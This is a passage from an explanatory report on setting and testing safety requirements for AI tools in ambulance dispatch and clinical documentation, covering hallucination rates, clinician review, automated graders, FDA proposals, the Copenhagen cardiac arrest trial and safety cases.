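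The clinicians then grade each error by the harm it could cause if the crew relied on it, and each grade gets its own limit. The limits below are invented.

| Grade | Meaning | Limit for summaries that reach the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | Could contribute to death or lasting injury | At most 1 in 1,000 contains such an error |
| Moderate | Could delay or change treatment, with a temporary effect | At most 2 in 100 |
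| Minor | Would not affect treatment | At most 20 in 100 |

A single limit on all errors would let a developer offset a missing allergy by correcting a few misspelt names. Even the limit on severe errors is fairly loose for a busy service. With 500,000 calls a year, it would allow 500 summaries with a severe error, although crews would discover many of those errors when they examined the patient.

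The limits apply to whole summaries because error rates per sentence are easy to misread. If 1% of sentences contain an error and errors are independent, the chance that all 30 sentences in a summary are correct is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%, so about 26% of 30-sentence summaries contain at least one error. Reducing that to 1% would require an error rate of about 1 in 3,000 sentences.

Errors may not be independent, since a model that confuses the caller with the patient may do so in several sentences of one note. If notes are 30 sentences long and 1% of sentences are wrong, the share of faulty notes could be from 1%, if every sentence in the faulty notes is wrong, to 30%, if no note has more than one error. Limiting the share of faulty notes directly avoids this uncertainty. It also doesn't depend on whether testers count "takes warfarin and is not breathing" as one claim or two.

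Testers can use a recording to check the facts behind any advice in the text, but not to judge whether the advice is good. For that, they need the methods described for sepsis, such as a list of forbidden actions or a panel of specialists.

### Error rates in clinical text

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari et al., 2025) used a similar scheme on 450 consultation notes written by GPT-4. Doctors compared the notes with the transcripts, looking for hallucinations (statements the transcript doesn't support) and omissions. They called an error major if it could affect diagnosis or treatment.

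| Error | Sentences examined | Sentences with an error | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 12,999 in the notes | 191 (1.47%) | 84 |
| Omission | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 |

Even a hallucination rate of 1.47% per sentence adds up over notes that averaged 29 sentences. There was about one major hallucination for every five notes (84 in total) and almost two major omissions for every three notes (286 in total). A requirement that addressed only invented content would not have covered 77% of the major errors.

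These figures are averages across 18 versions of the software. Asgari and colleagues report that better prompts and workflows brought major errors below the rates other studies had found in notes written by people. That comparison is weak because the other studies counted errors differently. Several of the team also worked for Tortus, which sells an AI scribe (software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note). GPT-4 is now several generations old, so a hospital can use the method but has to measure its own product's error rates.

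Published hallucination rates vary too much for a hospital to use one as an estimate. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6%. It also cites a review of 30 such studies, only one of which analysed the risks to patients.

Treatment advice may contain more errors than summaries do. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (2026) tested six language models on treatment decisions for stroke. A model working alone had a mean hallucination rate of 33.6% and a mean omission rate of 38.5%. Dividing the work among cooperating copies, called agents, reduced these rates to 20.6% and 24.5%. The researchers also rated harmfulness on a three-point scale, which is more useful for setting limits than the error rates alone.

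The type of error a model makes can suggest a control. In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, small models summarised reports of operations to remove clots from arteries in the brain. Four models had hallucination rates of 23–25%, and 45% of the hallucinations were about which side the vessel was on. Software could extract "left" or "right" from both the report and the summary and withhold the summary if they differed. This fixed rule would address the most common hallucination without retraining, although it would need care with reports that mention both sides.

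Many studies still don't count errors. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* (2026) reviews 11 studies, of which only two measured hallucinations or other errors. One of them found no fabricated answers to 60 questions from carers, but the true rate could still be almost 5%. The review also cites evidence that language models elaborate on fabricated clinical details in up to 82% of cases. A robustness test for the crew summary could therefore include calls in which the caller names a medicine that doesn't exist. The summary should report what the caller said without adding a dose or a purpose.

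Some researchers ask clinicians to rate whole notes. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024), notes by a language model scored an average of 4.52 out of 5 for correctness, against 4.90 for notes by physicians. The difference in mediocre ratings was larger, with 13 of the 150 ratings of the model's notes at 3 out of 5, compared with two for the physicians' notes. Ratings like these suit requirements on readability, but limits on harm should be based on counts of errors, because the ratings don't show whether a note contained a dangerous one.

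### Review by the clinician

Suppliers usually expect a clinician to correct the draft, so the number of errors that reach the patient depends on how many the clinician finds. *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro et al., 2025) describes a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors answered 18 patient messages with the help of AI drafts, four of which contained planted errors. On average, the doctors missed about two-thirds of these errors, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Doctors sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

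The study was small, and its doctors were answering messages from patients they didn't know, but it shows why a team shouldn't assume that review removes most errors. Suppose at most 1 in 1,000 final summaries may contain a severe error. If reviewers catch a third of severe errors, the limit for the drafts is 1.5 per 1,000. If they catch 80%, it rises to 5 per 1,000. Improving review that much, if the team can achieve it, would reduce severe errors in the final summaries as much as having a model that makes about a third as many.

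The screen could link each claim to the moment in the recording that supports it, so a reviewer can check "takes warfarin" in a few seconds. Links don't help with omissions, but a fixed list of headings does. If the summary must include a line for allergies, it will read "allergies: not mentioned" when the model has found none, and a reviewer who remembers the caller talking about penicillin can correct that line.

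An interface requirement might be that reviewers, spending at most 60 seconds per summary, correct at least 80% of planted severe errors, including omissions, and introduce errors into no more than 2% of correct claims (these numbers are invented). Without the time limit, reviewers could find nearly all the errors by replaying the whole call, but then the model would save them no time.

During a cardiac arrest call, the handler may be unable to review the draft while the crew is on its way, because they are counting chest compressions with the caller. The service could have a colleague review the summary, or require the unreviewed draft to meet the limit of 1 in 1,000. It could also send the crew only the facts the handler has typed, and leave the generated summary until after the call.

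#### NHS England's guidance on AI scribes

In *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, NHS England (2025) expects clinicians to review the output before acting on it, and expects organisations to train them for this. It applies DCB0129 and DCB0160 to these products and warns organisations that they may be liable for harm.

NHS England's guidance distinguishes software that only transcribes speech from software that also summarises it. A user can easily check a transcript, but summarising involves choosing what to leave out. NHS England considers software that does this likely to qualify as a medical device. The guidance leaves the error limits to suppliers and the organisations that use their products. A hospital that follows the guidance will have a hazard log entry for errors in notes, but it still needs to decide how many severe errors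 it can accept and estimate what share of them its clinicians will catch.

### Penda Health: when the model reviews the clinician

The roles can also be reversed, so that a clinician writes the record and a language model looks for mistakes. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, tried this with AI Consult, a tool that used GPT-4o. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) reports the results from 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, where clinicians were randomly assigned to work with or without the tool.

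AI Consult ran in the background as clinicians filled in the record, and it graded concerns by colour. Green meant no concerns. Yellow meant a moderate concern, which the clinician could choose to read. Red meant a possible danger to the patient, and the clinician had to view the advice before continuing. The clinician always made the final decision. The interface applies the idea of grading harm by interrupting the clinician's work only for the most serious concerns.

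Independent physicians then reviewed the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. That was one fewer diagnostic error for about every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for about every 14.

These gains also depended on a change in how Penda introduced the tool. At first, clinicians with and without the tool left a red concern unresolved in a similar share of visits, about 35–40%. (The tool also ran for the comparison group, but its output stayed hidden.) Then colleagues who already used the tool showed others how it helped, managers measured how each clinician responded to the alerts, and the clinics recognised those who used it well. The share of visits that ended with a red concern fell to about 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

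Nearly the same advice had little effect until the clinics helped people use it, so a requirement on the advice alone would not have covered this difference. The safety case for such a tool needs requirements on how clinics introduce it, for example that the share of visits ending in red falls below an agreed level within two months in each clinic.

The evidence is limited because the reviewing physicians saw only the records, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write more may make care look better than it was. Patients' reports of whether they had recovered did not differ significantly between the groups. Some of the researchers worked for OpenAI, which made the model. Unresolved red concerns also measure agreement with the model, so a clinic that rewarded clinicians for clearing these concerns could encourage them to accept wrong advice. A second measure, such as how often clinicians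 reject planted bad advice, would guard against that.

### Automated graders

Checking text by hand is slow. To show with 95% confidence that at most 1 summary in 1,000 contains a severe error, clinicians would have to check 2,995 summaries and find no severe errors. At ten minutes each, that is about 500 hours of work, and they might have to repeat it for a new version of the model. Developers therefore use a second language model to grade the output of the first, an approach known as LLM-as-a-judge.

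Wrong claims are rare, so a grader's high agreement with clinicians proves as little as overall accuracy did for the cardiac arrest model. This limitation applies to the proposal described in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), in which engineers and radiologists audit a grader against acceptance rates above 95%. Innolitics is a consultancy that sells this kind of testing.

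A team needs to know how many wrong claims the grader catches and how many correct ones it flags. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 claims are wrong, and that the grader catches 80 of them and flags 2% of the 9,900 correct ones, which is 198. It then flags 278 claims, and the error rate appears to be 2.78% instead of 1%. If the team knows both of the grader's rates, it can correct the result:

true error rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-flag rate)

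With these numbers, the formula gives (0.0278 − 0.02) ÷ (0.80 − 0.02) = 1%. However, the result is sensitive to small errors in the false-flag rate. If the team believed the rate was 2.5% instead of 2%, it would calculate an error rate of about 0.4%, which could make a model that fails its requirement appear to pass comfortably.

A safer use of the grader is to choose which claims clinicians read. They check every claim it flags and a random sample of those it approves, which lets them estimate how many errors it misses. In the example, they would read the 278 flagged claims plus the sample, instead of all 10,000.

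The team also has to test the grader on severe errors separately. To show with 95% confidence that the grader catches at least 90% of them, the team would need it to catch 29 out of 29. If only 1 summary in 1,000 contains a severe error, the team would have to review about 29,000 summaries to find 29, so it will probably have to plant errors. These should include omissions and changes of certainty, not just invented facts, which may be easier to detect.

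Finally, the grader should not share the weaknesses of the model it grades. If both work from a transcript with "now breathing" in place of "not breathing", the grader will approve a summary that is dangerously wrong. Checking a sample against the audio would expose this error. A grader built on the same language model as the summariser may also misread the same phrases. The FDA has raised this issue, according to Innolitics. It suggests that any person or language model that judges a device's output should be independent of both the device's manufacturer and the model's developer.

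### The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

That suggestion comes from *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that the FDA published on 18 August 2026. The paper asks for comments and imposes no requirements, and the FDA stresses that it is neither draft nor final guidance.

The paper grades the risk of a software function on two scales: how independently the function acts, and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four levels of independence. The table adds an invented ambulance-service example for each level.

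| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Gives information without directing an action | Summarises the patient's history for the crew |
| Gives information that directs an action | Tells the crew which drug to prepare |
| Acts under a professional's supervision | Prepares a drug order for a paramedic to approve |
| Acts autonomously | Cancels an ambulance without asking anyone |

An output can rank low on one scale and high on the other. Recommending hydrocortisone for poison ivy and advising on a dose of insulin are both only information, but Innolitics notes that the FDA rates the insulin advice as much riskier. Likewise, software that prescribed antibiotics by itself for a confirmed throat infection would pose less risk than software that started clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. In the FDA's view, adding "talk to your doctor" does not make advice less directive. A conversation can start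 with general information and drift towards telling a patient what to do, so the FDA is considering testing whole conversations.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the FDA's two scales with the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971. The comparison is useful, but a model's independence is only part of the probability, because it affects whether someone will stop an error but not how often the model makes one. A supervised model that is often wrong, with reviewers who catch a third of its errors, could cause more harm than an autonomous model that is almost always right. A team could use the FDA's scales to decide how much evidence it needs, and then estimate the probability of harm from the model's measured error rate and the measured share of errors that reviewers catch.

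The FDA is considering an approach to evidence modelled on how doctors qualify. A device would first go through a set of benchmark tests, similar to an exam, and then be tested in more realistic conditions to show that it works. One proposal is to run the same input repeatedly, because a generative model may write a safe summary of a call on one run and omit an allergy on the next. The FDA would evaluate the finished product, not just the underlying language model.

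#### What the responses disagree about

By the time comments closed in October, the paper had drawn more than 500 responses with very different advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Lenz's objection bears most directly on decomposition. Lenz objects that acceptance criteria should come from design inputs, the requirements that a manufacturer sets before building a product, but the paper doesn't discuss how to write those for a device whose outputs vary. In Lenz's view, this question should arguably come before any discussion of how to assess risk. Limits on claims, graded by harm, are one possible answer.

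The boundaries between levels are also in dispute. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) supports the two scales but says that manufacturers and reviewers have no consistent basis for placing a device on them. In the crew summary, for example, "history of heart failure" is information, but a crew may treat "history of heart failure, avoid fluids" as an instruction. The Chamber asks for objective criteria and worked examples, and warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to base designs on the categories instead of the risk. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the FDA's paper doesn't specify how much evidence each combination of independence and severity would require, or which functions count as medical devices.

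The choice of comparator could change the acceptance criteria most. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes the FDA as suggesting a comparison with a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice". ATA Action, which lobbies for telemedicine, wants the FDA to compare a device with the care patients would otherwise get. The group argues that in some rural and poor areas this means a six-month wait or no care at all (Pennic, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*, 2026).

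A tool can be worse than a good doctor and still help someone who has no doctor, as ATA Action argues. But the alternative to the tool differs from place to place, and a product approved because it was better than no care could later replace a clinician somewhere else. A requirement that relies on a comparison with the available alternative should therefore name the setting, and approval should apply only there. In the ambulance service, the realistic alternative to a generated summary is the notes that handlers already type, so the service can count severe errors in both.

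The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that studies before launch test only one version on one group of patients and can bankrupt small companies. Lenz notes that the FDA has made similar offers before and has been reluctant to follow through. Relying more on later monitoring is reasonable for minor errors but not for severe ones. If 1% of the crew summaries contained a severe error and clinicians checked 50 summaries a week, they would find one severe error every two weeks on average. With 500,000 calls a year, crews would receive about 190 summaries with severe errors in that time.

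*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, on the grounds that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. This reasoning fits the model's draft, because a developer can measure and improve its error rate. It fits the clinician's review less well, because the hospital decides how long a clinician has for each note. If the safety of the final text depends on reviewers catching 80% of severe errors, the developer has to show that they can do so using its interface, and the hospital has to give them as much time as they had in the test.

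## Testing the parts and the whole

A model, a screen and a procedure can each meet their requirements without helping the ambulance service recognise more cardiac arrests. A team therefore has to test the parts separately and then test the service that uses them. Testing a part mostly depends on having enough suitable cases, while testing the service also needs real call handlers and callers.

### How many cases a test needs

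Suppose a model passes all *n* test cases. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, so a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below that value. The table shows how many cases a test needs when none, one or two of them fail.

| Limit on the failure rate | Cases needed if none fails | If one fails | If two fail |
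|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,400 | about 63,000 |

Only cases in which the failure could occur help to show how rare it is. Even if a model missed no arrests, a service with 2,000 arrests a year would need 15 years of recordings to show that the model misses fewer than 1 in 10,000.

Allowing no failures keeps the test short but rejects many good models. If the limit is 1%, a model that fails in 0.5% of cases has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without a failure.

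The team also has to set the number of cases and permitted failures before it starts. If it responds to one failure in the first 59 cases by adding 34 more cases, to reach the 93 in the table, a model that fails in 5% of cases will pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Testing successive versions also raises the chance that an inadequate one will pass. If ten inadequate versions each have an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass.

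#### A small subgroup

Suppose a model recognises 36 of 40 cardiac arrests in Welsh-language calls. Its detection rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 76% to 97%. The example requirement for Welsh calls was 85%, so the model may comfortably meet it or may miss almost a quarter of these arrests.

To show a recognition rate of at least 85% with 95% confidence on 40 calls, the model would have to recognise at least 38. A model with a true rate of 90% would do so less than a quarter of the time. The test would need about 280 calls to give that model an 80% chance of passing. If callers report 2% of the service's 2,000 arrests a year in Welsh, collecting those calls would take seven years.

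#### When the evidence cannot be had

The supplier could narrow the intended use by stating that the model does not cover calls in Welsh, and the software could switch the model off when the handler selects that language. A tester can check this rule with a few calls. However, Welsh speakers would then get no benefit from the model, and the software would need a separate rule for callers who change language halfway through.

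A team can also test the component in pieces. The invented service would receive few cardiac arrest calls in Welsh, but about 10,000 Welsh calls a year about other problems. Testers could use those calls to measure how well the software transcribes Welsh, then test the classifier on transcripts of English arrest calls translated into Welsh. Translated transcripts are weaker evidence than real Welsh arrest calls because they do not reproduce how a panicking Welsh speaker describes a dying relative.

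For very low failure rates, the service could meet the requirement with two safeguards instead of one. Showing that a single safeguard fails in fewer than 1 case in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases, while showing that each of two safeguards fails in fewer than 1 in 100 takes about 300 cases per safeguard. The team would still have to show that the two safeguards fail independently.

If a system is already in use, narrowing its use may mean switching it off. In Seattle, the official who in 2019 warned the fire department about bias also recommended ways to reduce it, including a plan to share details with the public. The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026) reports that these recommendations apparently led to almost no action. According to EMS1, experts now want the city to suspend the system until it completes a public evaluation.

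### Test data from another place

Even a large test set may not resemble the calls a service receives. *Detecting Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Using Artificial Intelligence*, written jointly by staff of Corti and the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), describes pilots of Corti's software in France and Italy in 2018 and 2019. The model missed a smaller share of arrests than call-takers did, by 5.5 percentage points in France and 3.9 in Italy. The French test set contained only 117 arrests, so the improvement there amounts to about six calls.

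EENA compares these results with a 42.3% reduction in missed arrests in Denmark and suggests that more training data explains Denmark's better performance. The Danish model had 7,211 hours of data, while the French and Italian ones had 81 and 95. But the Danish figure must be a relative reduction, since dispatchers who miss about a quarter of arrests cannot improve by 42.3 percentage points. The French and Italian figures are in percentage points, so the comparison exaggerates the difference.

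More data would not remove every difference between services. EENA notes that services have different triage protocols and different policies on giving CPR instructions, and that call-takers vary in how closely they follow the protocols. These differences change the conversation that the model analyses. In Copenhagen, the dispatchers were nurses and paramedics, whose questions may differ from those of handlers without clinical training.

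Speech recognition can also have a much higher error rate on emergency calls than the general rate a supplier reports. Lee and colleagues describe a test on simulated French emergency calls in which Whisper, a general-purpose transcriber, had a word error rate of 35.8%, compared with 16.1% for a transcriber that researchers had adapted to such calls.

A service can find a serious mismatch cheaply by running the model on its own recordings before buying anything. With 300 local arrests and a detection rate of 85%, the 95% confidence interval would extend about four points either way, which is precise enough to reveal a fall from 85% to 75% but not to check small subgroups.

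### When the reference labels are uncertain

Test results also depend on which patients are counted as having been in cardiac arrest. An English study, *Predictors of recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest*, counts an arrest as missed if the service did not dispatch the call as a cardiac arrest but the crew or hospital later diagnosed one that had occurred before the crew arrived. Under this definition, a handler can "miss" an arrest that began after the call ended. The French and Italian pilots had a similar problem, because staff might label a case as cardiac arrest at any time from the crew's arrival to after admission to the emergency room.

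Suppose that 50 of 1,000 recorded arrests began after the call. A model that detects 91% of the other 950 would appear to detect only about 86% of all the arrests, and would fail a 91% requirement because of the labels.

Errors in the other direction matter more when the condition is rare. If 0.1% of the 498,000 calls without an arrest were mislabelled as arrests, the invented service's data would contain about 500 false arrest labels beside the 2,000 correct ones. A perfect model would then seem to miss a fifth of the calls labelled as arrests.

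Reviewers can listen to the recordings and mark which arrests showed any sign during the call. They should do this without knowing the model's output, or they may excuse its misses as undetectable. The team can then report the detection rate for all arrests and for those with a sign in the call.

"Recognised" needs an equally careful definition. It could mean that the handler suspected an arrest, sent a crew for one, or started CPR instructions, and each definition gives a different rate. Ambiguous definitions may partly explain why published recognition rates vary so widely, according to *Spontaneous trigger words associated with confirmed out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*.

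### The Copenhagen trial

In a trial from September 2018 to December 2019, Blomberg and colleagues tested whether a model that outperformed dispatchers would help them recognise more cardiac arrests. When the model suspected an arrest, a program randomly showed or suppressed the alert. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they heeded it, they were told to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately.

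The program randomised 5,242 calls. The researchers then excluded 4,283 false alerts and 305 other calls, such as repeated calls about the same patient and calls in which someone had already started CPR. This left 654 confirmed cardiac arrests.

| Result | Alert shown (318 arrests) | Alert suppressed (336 arrests) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 103 seconds | 102 seconds |
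| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Average time to CPR instructions | 151 seconds | 149 seconds |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The 2.6 percentage point difference in recognition has a 95% confidence interval from about −1.6 to 6.8, so the alert may have had no effect, or it may have helped dispatchers recognise up to one more arrest in every 15.

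The trial was too small to settle this. Blomberg and colleagues calculated the sample size to detect an improvement of 10 percentage points, the gap between the model and dispatchers in an earlier study. But dispatchers without alerts recognised 90.5% of the arrests in the trial, so even a perfect alert could not have added 10 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 2.6 points, the trial would have needed about 1,740 arrests in each group. At the Copenhagen trial's enrolment rate, that would have taken about seven years.

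#### Why the alerts made so little difference

Dispatchers recognised 77.5% of all arrests but 90.5% of those the model flagged, which suggests that the dispatchers and the model tended to recognise the same arrests. The model flagged about 943 arrests and missed 167. If dispatchers working alone missed 9.5% of the flagged arrests, that accounts for about 90 of their roughly 250 misses. The other 160 would be among the 167 that the model also missed. The overlap could be smaller, because the excluded calls may have been unusual, but this rough estimate supports the suggestion by Sujan and colleagues that there was little room for improvement.

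Dispatchers also seem to have ignored most of the alerts that could have helped. They missed 9.5% of the flagged arrests without an alert and 6.9% with one, or about 73% as many. Blomberg and colleagues attribute the result mainly to dispatchers not complying with alerts, and say they should have trained the dispatchers more. They also call for fewer false alerts. Heeding an alert meant sending a physician as well as an ambulance. Dispatchers might have been more willing to respond to a milder instruction, such as to ask about breathing again.

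Other explanations concern the screen and the design of the trial. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, the tool gave dispatchers no reason for its prediction. The same dispatchers also worked in both groups, so they may have learned from the alerts what to listen for and done better even when an alert was suppressed. Blomberg and colleagues list this as a limitation. The trial did not test any of these explanations.

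The trial randomised only calls that the model flagged, so it could not test whether the lack of an alert reassured dispatchers when the model missed an arrest. It also did not measure delays to other patients, because its main analysis excluded false alerts. A trial that switched the whole system on and off for randomly chosen shifts could measure both effects.

### Later studies and deployments

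When Lee and colleagues searched the literature in August 2026, the Copenhagen trial was still the only randomised trial they found of AI for recognising cardiac arrest calls. They found one other randomised trial of AI in ambulance dispatch, which tested a model that ranked patients when ambulances were scarce. Staff prioritised correctly in 68.3% of cases with the model and 62.5% without it, but Lee and colleagues rated the trial's risk of bias as high.

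Non-randomised studies mostly confirm that such models detect arrests well. In Sweden, a model recognised 86% of arrests, in a median time of 72 seconds compared with 94 for dispatchers. Dispatchers would not necessarily have acted 22 seconds sooner with an alert. The Copenhagen model was also about 20 seconds faster than dispatchers, but its alerts saved no time.

In *When the machine is wrong*, Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues (2023) studied the Copenhagen model's errors. According to Lee and colleagues, the missed arrests often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports of normal breathing, or language barriers. These problems could easily mislead a dispatcher too, which helps to explain why the model and dispatchers miss some of the same arrests.

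Copenhagen kept the system despite the trial's result. *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, by Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, describes it as in use there in July 2021.

Seattle has used Corti's AI on live calls since December 2023 for a different purpose. Beekman (2026) reports in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* that the software listens to all medical calls and prompts dispatchers to transfer less urgent ones to a nurse line. Callers sent there may wait hours for an ambulance. Corti announced that transfers had risen by 50%, but the fire department later corrected the figure to 32%. The department's medical director had also hoped that dispatchers would use the nurse line more consistently, but they did not.

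An increase in transfers shows that dispatchers respond to the prompts, but not whether they transfer the right patients. A system-level test would measure how many transferred callers turned out to need an ambulance urgently, and how long those callers waited. The department told Beekman it had no metrics to share on callers' outcomes, and the city does not track those waits. The medical director nevertheless said in 2025 that the system had been validated and that the next step was to use it for more serious calls.

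### The order of the tests

It makes sense to start with tests that are cheap and cannot harm patients. Each later test is more realistic and can reveal problems the earlier ones could not.

| Test | What it can refute | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stored recordings | The model detects enough arrests, overall and in each subgroup | Whether live audio is as good, and what handlers will do |
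| Simulated use | Handlers notice, understand and act on the output as the allocation assumes | Whether they behave the same way when real arrests are rare |
| Silent running | The software keeps up with live calls, and alerts are as frequent and as early as expected | Whether alerts change what handlers do |
| Live trial | The service recognises more arrests or starts CPR sooner | Rare harms, and effects in other services |

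In silent running, the model processes live calls, but the people handling them don't see its output. This is the best time to find technical faults. For example, the downtime in Copenhagen occurred because the server was too small. A few weeks of silent running at full call volume would probably have revealed this before the trial began.

The service can also use silent running to estimate how much a perfect alert could achieve, by comparing the arrests that the model flagged with those that unaided handlers recognised. In the Copenhagen trial, this comparison came from the group with suppressed alerts, after the researchers had chosen the sample size. If they had known beforehand that unaided dispatchers recognised 90.5% of flagged arrests, they could have planned a larger trial or improved the model first.

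A hidden alert raises an ethical problem if someone could still act on it. A supervisor watching the output live might see a probable arrest that the handler has missed, and staying silent could let the patient die. The service can avoid this by storing the output and opening it only after the call.

Before a live trial, the service should agree on what would end the trial early, such as a rise in the number of cardiac arrests that handlers miss when the model gives no alert. It should also allow for handlers behaving differently in the first weeks, when the alerts are new.

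The earlier tests are still needed after a system passes a later one. A live trial might include only 13 cardiac arrest calls in Welsh, too few to detect even a large problem, so the stored recordings would remain the main evidence for Welsh-language calls.

### Tracing a failed system test back

The team must distinguish a clear failure to meet a requirement, which requires a change to the system, from an inconclusive result, which may call for a larger trial. For example, if Copenhagen had adopted the sample requirement that handlers recognise at least 85% of arrests, the measured 77.5% would have been a clear failure, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about 75% to 80%. The effect of the alerts remained uncertain.

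To find what has to change, the team can compare each assumption behind the allocation with what the team measured. The next table does this for the original missed-arrest calculation, using the Copenhagen results. Copenhagen never used this allocation, so the comparison is only an illustration.

| Assumption | Copenhagen result |
|---|---|
| The model misses 15% of arrests | 15.0% |
| Handlers alone miss 25% | About 22.5%, although dispatchers saw alerts in some calls |
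| Handlers miss 60% of the arrests the model misses | About 96%, by the rough calculation above |
| Handlers ignore 30% of alerts for arrests they would otherwise miss | About 73%, with a 95% confidence interval from 43% to 100% |
| The model's silence reassures handlers in a tenth of the calls where it matters | Not measured |

The model performed as assumed, so its developer could fairly say that it had met its requirement. But the assumption about how much its misses would overlap with the dispatchers' was wrong. With a 96% overlap, about 14.4% of arrests would go unnoticed even if handlers acted on every alert, so improving the screen could not bring the service within a 10% limit. The team would have to return to the allocation and find a model that catches different arrests, or add another safeguard for the calls that both the model and the dispatchers tend to miss.

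If handlers ignore alerts because most are false, the threshold may be too low. If they ignore them because they don't understand the alert or dislike what the procedure makes them do next, the fault lies in the interface, the training or the procedure. Testers can separate these causes by running simulated calls and changing one factor at a time. For instance, two groups of handlers could use the same screen, with alerts that are right one time in six for one group and one time in three for the other.

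The records of individual calls are just as useful. For each patient who did not get CPR instructions, a reviewer can check in order whether the software was running, it raised an alert, the alert reached the right screen in time, the handler recognised the arrest, and instructions followed. The reviewer can then investigate the first step that failed.

In Copenhagen, this review would have revealed a problem that better alerts could not solve. Dispatchers in the group with alerts recognised 296 arrests but started CPR instructions in only 206, so at least 90 recognised arrests got no instructions. In at most 17 of these, the caller couldn't reach the patient. Other possible reasons include callers refusing or already knowing what to do, and dispatchers hesitating. If hesitation was common, the service needs a new requirement on procedure or training, and the hazard log needs an entry for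 arrests that dispatchers recognise but do not act on.

After any such change, the team has to repeat the tests that the change could affect. If it raises the threshold, for example, it has to measure detection again on stored recordings, then check in simulated calls whether handlers act on the less frequent alerts. The team can use the calls that exposed the fault to find a remedy, but it needs new calls to show that the remedy works.

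## Keeping the requirements valid when the model, the site or clinical practice changes

To choose which tests to repeat after a change, a team needs to know which requirements the change affects. A traceability table records this. The table below covers one hazard, handlers missing a cardiac arrest, and uses the 90% recognition target and the invented numbers from the earlier allocation.

| Allocated to | Requirement | Assumption behind it | Test | Owner |
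|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole service | Handlers recognise at least 90% of arrests | Handlers working alone miss 25% | Review of every confirmed arrest | Ambulance service |
| Trained model | It flags at least 91% of arrests | Live calls resemble the test recordings | At most 74 misses in 1,000 recorded arrests | Manufacturer |
| Trained model | It flags at most 0.7% of other calls | Four calls in 1,000 concern an arrest, so one alert in three is correct | Recordings of other calls | Manufacturer |
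| Interface and handlers | Handlers act on at least 80% of correct alerts in arrests that other handlers missed | One alert in three is correct | At least 87 successes in 100 simulated responses | Manufacturer for the screen, service for the handlers |
| Procedure and training | When the model misses an arrest, handlers recognise it at least nine-tenths as often as handlers without the model | Handlers still assess every call themselves | Simulated calls with and without the model | Ambulance service |
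| Model and handlers compared | Handlers alone miss at most 60% of the arrests the model misses | The service's handlers resemble those in the recordings | Past calls replayed through the model | Both |
| Fixed rule | The screen shows a fault within 5 seconds | The software can detect that the model has stopped | 50 planted faults | Manufacturer |

The assumptions matter most when something changes. A model may keep flagging 91% of arrests for years, but if handlers become less skilled, that may no longer be enough.

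### How the hazard log and the safety case use the table

The hazard log entry for missed arrests lists these requirements as controls and gives the remaining risk, about 97 missed arrests in every 1,000 by the earlier formula. The safety case is the argument that this risk is acceptable and that the controls work. Its claim that handlers miss at most 10% of arrests depends on a smaller claim for each row, the formula that combines them, and the test results. A critic who doubts the 60% overlap can then see which claims depend on it.

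*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) separates the argument about a trained model from the argument about the system around it, then connects the two. In its sepsis example, the clinical claim is that the system avoids recommending a vasopressor for a patient with high blood pressure. The technical claim is that training penalises the model for recommending one to such a patient. Developers need to link the two claims because, as the sepsis studies showed, a penalty in training does not guarantee safe recommendations.

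British nuclear operators adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and other industries followed. Habli and colleagues acknowledge critics' objection that no robust evidence shows that regulating through safety cases works. A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise, as the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod highlighted. A reviewer therefore has to look for gaps in the argument as well as missing documents.

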